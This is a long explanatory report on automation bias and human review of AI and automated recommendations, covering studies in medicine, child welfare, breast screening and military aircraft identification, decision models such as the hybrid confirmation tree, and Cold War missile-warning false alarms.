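Operators trained in AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered evaluating its output critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations on six cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six, and scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed advice than they would have with none.

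Experience helps more, but only partly. The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites compared radiologists at three levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45 percent. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust it. Operators of a real system that is nearly always right would have much longer to build that trust.

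### Soldiers and civilians identifying aircraft

Military operators often have only seconds to check a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

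People who knew least about AI switched their answer after about 20 percent of AI suggestions. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. But switching was sometimes the right choice, so these rates mainly measure how much people relied on the AI. Participants got only about 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for spotting a mistake in the AI's advice.

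In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 percent.

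The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public responded almost equally to tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they can't prove it because cadets differ from civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later.

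The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. The totals roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Distrust can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

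### When child-welfare scores were wrong

Some of the best field evidence that operators can catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline's call workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool, much simpler than today's language models, that turned hundreds of pieces of data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20.

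One of the tool's two models estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home, and the other estimated the chance of another report about the child. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If the score for removal reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

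The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores. Live database searches sometimes returned zeros for families that did have a record. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct data to see how workers had responded to errors that nobody knew about at the time. Creating such errors for an experiment would have been unethical.

The call workers used the tool but didn't follow its scores blindly. Among cases whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, they sent 58 percent for investigation before the tool was introduced and 71 percent afterwards. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose investigation for almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and only about 30 percent of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those in the first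 group and 15 percent of those in the second. The call workers had apparently noticed danger that the displayed score understated.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the overestimated cases only in the highest range. Of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, workers sent 66 percent for investigation, compared with 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Workers and their supervisors closed the rest.

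That difference is modest, and it doesn't show how much the approval rule mattered. Some workers may have sent doubtful cases for investigation to avoid asking a supervisor, and some supervisors may have refused bad requests. Without a comparison group of workers who could close cases freely, these two effects can't be separated. A great many overrides still happened even though they required approval.

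De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers could listen to the call and open the original records, which still contained the information that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who join later may never develop that skill, but the study could not test this.

The recalculated score was also only an estimate of risk. A case that the tool wrongly scored at 18 might have had a true score of 17 and still have deserved a visit. Home visits provide no information about families nobody visited, so the study can't be used to determine how many children the workers' overrides left in danger.

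### The case for deferring

The call workers had information that the tool lacked. Many operators don't, and the argument for them to follow the AI is strong. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and an operator 70 percent, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the operator wrong in 27 percent of cases, and the reverse is true in 7 percent. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 79 percent of the time.

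Philosophers call this the track-record argument. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes its strictest version, in which a more reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons altogether. People who instead give their own weaker judgment some weight will sometimes overrule the better judge, and they will usually be wrong when they do.

Studies of professional overrides support the argument. Angelova and colleagues, for example, found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

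Hiring managers have shown a similar weakness. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers, a simpler tool than modern AI. Managers who hired against the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average, even when their applicants were similar. If the managers had mostly been acting on good information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved the results.

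Aviation has gone further and made it a rule that pilots defer to an automated system. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which is much older than today's AI. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals and, if a collision is close, issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

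On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone at two stations, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb. They kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS command, repeated his instruction. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS command to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on the two planes, most of them children.

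The Russian crew had some reason to follow the controller, because guidance at the time was inconsistent about whether the controller or the alert took priority. The year before, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in the same way, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite an alert to climb. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified its procedures. Pilots must now follow the alert even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an alert, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

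This rule makes sense because the system has one narrow task, engineers have tested it extensively, and pilots have only seconds to act. Coordination between aircraft matters just as much. Even a pilot who correctly sees a better option than the system's instruction can cause a collision by overriding it, because the other crew is manoeuvring on the assumption that both will comply.

Few other AI recommendations meet these conditions. Sepsis alerts do not, because sepsis varies greatly between patients, a nurse usually has time to examine the patient, and no other machine depends on the nurse complying. Time pressure alone is a poor reason to defer. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also had very little time. Horowitz and Kahn attribute that accident partly to an error in the automated system and partly to a practice of relying on its automatic settings.

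### What an operator can add

How much an operator can improve on an AI depends on what each of them knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information as the most it could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. What an AI adds to a person's knowledge is the value of both together minus the value of the person's knowledge alone:

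v(AI | human) = v(AI, human) − v(human)

Similarly, the operator adds v(AI, human) − v(AI), the value of the two together minus the value of the AI alone. If the operator has read only records that the AI has already used well, the operator adds almost nothing, however skilled they are.

Using the same data as the AI can also make people overconfident. Suppose 10 percent of similar patients have a disease, and a positive blood test is six times as likely in patients who have it as in those who don't. A positive result raises the chance of disease to 40 percent. If an AI has read the same test and also reports 40 percent, the doctor has learned nothing. But a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence will count the test twice and conclude that the chance is 80 percent. This mistake, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect, makes errors harder to catch because the doctor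 takes the AI's agreement as confirmation and stops looking.

Their model predicts different results depending on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

- With little overlap, the AI's advice helps even people who double-count the shared part.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a strong one brings enough new information to compensate.
- With high overlap, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

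The model also implies that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually do best in every case. This is a mathematical result and depends on people continuing to double-count data the system has already used. An institution could change that by teaching operators which data those are.

New information can justify an override even when the AI is much more accurate than the operator. In the example with accuracies of 90 and 70 percent, the odds that the AI is wrong in a disagreement are 7 to 27. If overriding a correct recommendation is as bad as following a wrong one, the operator should override only after learning something that is at least four times as likely to be true when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A dialysis catheter missing from the system's records may well meet that standard, but a vague feeling that the case is unusual rarely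 will. When following a wrong recommendation is the worse mistake, weaker evidence is enough.

Lange reaches a similar position from philosophy. He rejects the view that an AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, partly because the person may know something the AI has not considered. He proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area where the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The exception for disagreement depends on how independent the second judge is, and researchers have tested this independence in experiments with human tiebreakers.

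The fourth exception is the most useful to an operator and the hardest to apply, because few operators know what information a system has used. A nurse can't tell from an alert whether a sepsis model already accounts for leukaemia. A short list of the system's inputs beside each recommendation would often make this clear.

### Do explanations solve the problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether operators spot mistakes more easily when the AI explains its reasoning. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's improvement over working alone was greater when the AI gave an explanation. But a persuasive explanation can raise accuracy by getting people to follow an AI that is usually right, without helping them recognise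 when it is wrong.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

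The study's figures give only limited support to that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain output. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80 percent of cases right instead of 75, so some of the benefit came from better advice. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right. But the researchers found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

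The third kind of output, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, often misled radiologists when it was wrong. They followed a wrong first choice in 63 percent of cases when the accompanying explanation was correct and 80 percent when it was not. The format is close to how doctors usually reason, which may have made it look as if someone had already weighed the alternatives.

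Citations can also mislead operators when they seem to support a wrong answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The drop is very large, though the numbers are small.

The physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. The AI was right on 93 percent of questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 66 percent where they did not. But nearly half of its wrong answers also came with a source that seemed to support them, so checking the citations will catch many errors while making the errors it misses more convincing.

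Operators may gain more from seeing evidence that the AI did not select. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends displaying data in context. Its example is a heart-rate alarm that keeps sounding for a marathon runner, whose resting heart rate is naturally low. A nurse who sees the runner's normal rate beside the alarm can judge the alarm without an explanation of how the system works.

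The child-welfare tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing workers the inputs to each score might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed a zero where a family had a long history. They also think it might have made the fault harder to notice, if workers had trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

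## Does asking a second person correct the error?

An operator who doubts a recommendation can ask a second person, but that person may find the case just as hard and may also be swayed by seeing the AI's answer. A procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree prevents the AI's answer from swaying either person. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie.

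In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision. They reanalysed 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the tiebreaks by taking every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI and calculating what each pair and the AI would have decided.

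The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. Its main drawback is that it takes up a second person's time. The second person had to break the tie in 49 percent of cases when spotting fake hotel reviews, and in 22 percent when judging whether book reviews were positive. The rate was lowest, at 20 percent, when experienced doctors classified growths in colonoscopy videos.

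When people also saw an explanation of the AI's advice, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 further comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time. A tiebreaker who is almost guessing adds little, and people did better there by relying on the AI, which was 87 percent accurate.

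If everyone errs independently, and people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the tree is right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, two people outvote a wrong AI, and in the third, the tiebreaker sides with a right AI against a mistaken first person. If the AI is 90 percent accurate and people are 70 percent accurate, the tree is right 86.8 percent of the time, less often than the AI alone. The tree beats this AI only if people are more than 75 percent accurate. At 75 percent, each person's odds of being right are 3 to 1, so two who agree have combined odds of 9 to 1, the same as the AI's.

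### Better on average, worse when the AI fails

Stopping a wrong answer from the AI takes two rejections, as with the escalation norm in the worked example, but only one when people receive advice. Requiring two is a weakness when errors are serious.

In Berger and colleagues' data, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was wrong in these disputes, the tiebreaker rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, while people who had received the AI's advice kept their own correct view 80 percent of the time. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker upheld its answer 71 percent of the time, while people who had received the advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time.

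People who disagreed with the AI's advice usually rejected it, whether it was wrong (80 percent) or right (66 percent). Tiebreakers rejected 47 percent of the wrong answers and 29 percent of the right ones, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart and much less likely to reject either. They still caught slightly fewer of the AI's errors than a coin toss would, probably because cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people.

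The tree does better on average because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. Per 1,000 cases, Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that the tree makes about 80 more correct decisions than people with advice when the AI is right, and about 27 fewer when it is wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the tree is a clear improvement. If following a wrong recommendation is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the tree does more harm than good, even without counting the cost of paying the tiebreaker. The threshold is closer to two when calculated from the dispute rates alone.

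The tree still correctly identified more of the positive cases, such as cancers or deepfakes, in all 10 datasets, because an AI that is usually right also detects some that people miss. The danger is greatest where the AI's own failures cause most of the serious harm.

The result of the worked example reverses when its cost formula uses the tiebreakers' rates. Of the 1,100 disputed recommendations, the reviewer now accepts about 64 wrong ones, at a cost of 6,360, and rejects about 284 right ones, at a cost of 2,842. The reviews add 1,100, so escalating costs 10,302 in total, compared with 9,800 for overriding every time and 12,000 for deferring every time.

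The operator could also reconsider alone. At the rates for people who received advice, that would cost 8,868, less than any other option. The operator would reject many correct recommendations, but those mistakes cost little in this example.

These totals are so close that small changes would reorder them. If the reviewer caught just over 51 percent of the wrong recommendations instead of 47, escalation would have a lower total than overriding every time. The rates also come from tasks in which the AI erred far more often than the 2 percent in the example. The tiebreakers did not know that a colleague had objected, or why. A physician who hears that the patient has a dialysis catheter knows where to look, so a real reviewer may catch more errors than these figures suggest.

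### How arbiters treat an AI's flags in breast screening

In breast screening, people do know when there is a disagreement. In Britain's programme, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers often make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

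In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what would happen if an AI system from Google replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up, so they knew about many cancers that the original screening had missed. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. Some of these had been read by two humans and others by a human and the AI. The arbitration decisions did not affect the women's care.

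At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI and the first reader disagreed in 9.4 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for two human readers. With the AI, total reading time still fell by 36 percent at that centre and 44 percent at the other, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

The arbiters overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled 93 correct flags, 13 on cancers that the original screening had caught and 80 on cancers that doctors found later, either between screenings or at the next one.

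Judging by its reported detection rates, the AI had flagged roughly 105 of those later cancers, so the arbiters overruled about three-quarters of its correct flags on them. They also overruled 74 percent of its false alarms, which means they hardly distinguished the AI's correct flags on cancers that people had missed the first time from its mistaken ones.

The AI's errors were partly to blame. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 overruled cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. An arbiter who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the flag. In other cases the AI marked the cancer correctly but also marked harmless spots, which may have made it look unreliable.

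Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 33 percent of the later cancers when one reader was the AI, and 14 percent when both were human. After arbitration, those figures fell to 8 and 6 percent. Screening with the AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 without it, and recalled 3.9 percent of women, compared with 4.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same AI at five screening services, had simulated replacing the second reader with the AI and predicted that detection would rise by 17.7 percent. The two studies used different samples, and a simulation can't fully predict how arbiters will respond to an AI.

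Arbiters in Warren and colleagues' study could see which marks came from the AI and may have given those marks less weight. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, offers some evidence that radiologists do this. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any case that at least one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion among radiologists. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened to each kind of flag. The last column below is calculated from its counts.

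| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 28.3 |

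The discussion group was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the AI had. But 22 percent of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. These shares would probably have been closer if the group had applied the same standard to both kinds of flag.

Mistrust of the AI is one explanation. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports another from the researchers, that the AI may respond to signs radiologists find hard to see. The researchers also had not yet counted the cancers among women the group did not recall, so the group may have missed cancers in some cases and been right not to recall in others.

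Trials that measure the whole screening process have found larger benefits than Warren and colleagues did, but they used AI differently. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this process caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without AI. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

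In the MASAI trial, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced reading work by 44 percent, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the recall rate was 2.2 percent with AI and 2.0 percent without. The trial can't show how much a second opinion contributed, because the AI and the radiologists did not judge independently. But the results suggest that having a second radiologist read every mammogram is a poor use of radiologists' time if an AI can pick out the cases that need a second reading.

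*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women that hid part of the AI's assessment until the radiologist had given a reading. A "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the AI classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their reading after 1,077. Of the women in those cases, 204 had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the rejected alerts.

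Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were at a very early stage, confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have become dangerous. Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

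### What makes a second opinion useful

Radiologists in PRAIM had to form their own view before the alert appeared, and other studies suggest that this order matters. An AI that reports nothing suspicious can discourage a radiologist from searching. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 cancers or other findings that the AI had missed. On those cases, radiologists working without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity than those who saw its output.

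Some of this risk remained in PRAIM. Its AI also tagged mammograms as normal in the worklist before radiologists opened them, and the radiologists spent less time on the tagged mammograms. They still found 20 cancers among them.

A second reader who sees a human's verdict may be swayed as well. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check first readings by an AI or another radiologist. The radiologists could see the first reader's marks and confirm, dismiss or add to them. Across all the readings, they found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed. These were hard cases, and no group read the mammograms without seeing the marks, so the study can't show how much the marks contributed to the misses.

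The second readers were more suspicious of the AI than of their colleagues, and their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6 to 19.1 percent, so an institution that can't hide the first reading should probably disclose its source. But the same suspicion also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct marks by the AI. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (81 percent, compared with 85 percent when a radiologist did) because the AI raised more false alarms.

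Hiding a verdict is harder outside an experiment, because an operator who escalates has already revealed a doubt, and withholding the reason could be dangerous. A sensible compromise is to describe the evidence and ask what the reviewer would do before mentioning the AI's recommendation. For example, a nurse could tell the physician about the patient's low blood pressure and dialysis catheter, and mention the sepsis alert only after the physician has suggested a treatment.

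Even people who judge a case separately can make correlated errors. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto quotes Sarah Verboom, a Dutch researcher whose team found that radiologists made more mistakes on mammograms that an AI was uncertain about. Sending those cases to a person may still be the best use of that person's time, but reviewers will be less reliable on them than on ordinary cases. An institution that estimates its reviewers' accuracy from routine work will therefore overestimate their accuracy on these cases.

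People and AI can also miss different cancers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. The radiologists saw the AI's result only in the consensus discussion, after they had read each mammogram. The AI found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, raising detection by 9.5 percent, but missed 13 that at least one of them had caught.

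All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to replace both radiologists with this AI, even though it found more cancers than the average radiologist did. To find the 10 extra cancers, radiologists had to discuss 861 more cases and recall 149 more women.

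A reviewer who has information that the AI lacks can still weigh it badly. The arbiters in Warren and colleagues' study could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Earlier images were available for 75 percent of the cancers on which they overruled the AI, compared with about 50 percent of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. The researchers suggest that some arbiters were reassured when they saw no change since the last screening, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same three years apart.

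Greater skill is the most dependable advantage a second person can have. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI, using the five datasets in which the same people had worked both with and without it. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree was 17 percentage points more accurate than AI advice when the first person came from the bottom third, and 5.6 points more accurate when both people came from the top third. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it was between 1 and 3.3 points less accurate than AI advice. An institution that assigns tiebreaks to whoever is free may therefore get worse decisions than it would without a second person.

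Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a similar pattern in a workflow that sent mammograms to a breast specialist when the AI had flagged them but the first radiologist had not recalled the woman. When the first reader was a general radiologist, the recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.4 percent and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38 to 3.89 percent, which implies that about a third more cancers were found. When the first reader was a breast specialist, neither cancer detection nor the share of recalled women with cancer changed significantly.

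## How have military crews handled doubtful computer warnings?

The US missile-warning system gave its officers a second kind of sensor that detects a different physical effect. This is a more independent check than a second radiologist, who usually looks at the same mammogram as the first. Cold War records describe what the officers did when their displays disagreed. Their satellites, radars and message processors were much simpler than modern AI, so these cases are evidence about automation and chains of command, not about how often AI errs.

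### The missile-warning ladder

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system worked. Satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

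Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed this data and sent its results to the other three, so an officer at SAC could compare the direct data with NORAD's results on separate displays. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD.

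When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a conference call at one of three levels:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers at the four posts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites and then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. SAC could order bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for the conference to reach a conclusion.
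- A threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could order early steps to help forces survive an attack, such as getting an airborne command post off the ground.
- A missile attack conference added the president and all other senior officials. A nuclear attack needed the president's authority.

Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
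|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Only about one display conference in a thousand led to a threat assessment. Heat sources that resembled a missile, or changes to the sensors, triggered most of the routine conferences. The designers accepted this because a less sensitive system might miss a launch. Computer faults also produced false warnings, perhaps two or three times a year according to NORAD, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

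*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a third threat assessment conference in 1980, on 6 June. This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level.

Real missiles prompted only one of the four threat assessments. During a submarine exercise in March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

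An earlier memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), describes an officer who broke the norm of escalating warnings. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered the call but did not make it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

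Odom found the call "chilling", but noted that the president would have received only the same uncertain data, which were too weak to support a confident decision. As in Shah and colleagues' analysis of review, asking someone senior helps little if the answer can't change the action. But a president who joins late has even less time to act if better data arrive.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

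On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

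By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote within days of the incident and had the military's reports, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

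Test software had somehow fed its simulated attack into the regular display. Newspapers incorrectly reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines, then many more. Staff at NORAD told SAC by phone that they saw no launches. Within two minutes of the first indication, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles after six minutes, and the Pentagon's showed 200 missiles from submarines after twelve minutes and, shortly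 afterwards, 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

The officers soon concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different figures. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But Pacific Command had instructions to prepare its airborne command post whenever such a conference met. The plane took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat.

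Odom's telephone calls to Brzezinski probably took place on 3 June. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November, while Kimball dates them to 3 June. The hour fits June better, though Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later.

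The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display looked normal because it received its data by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

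NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration, still connected to the other posts, to find the fault. The false attack appeared again on 6 June despite a software change made after the first alarm, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

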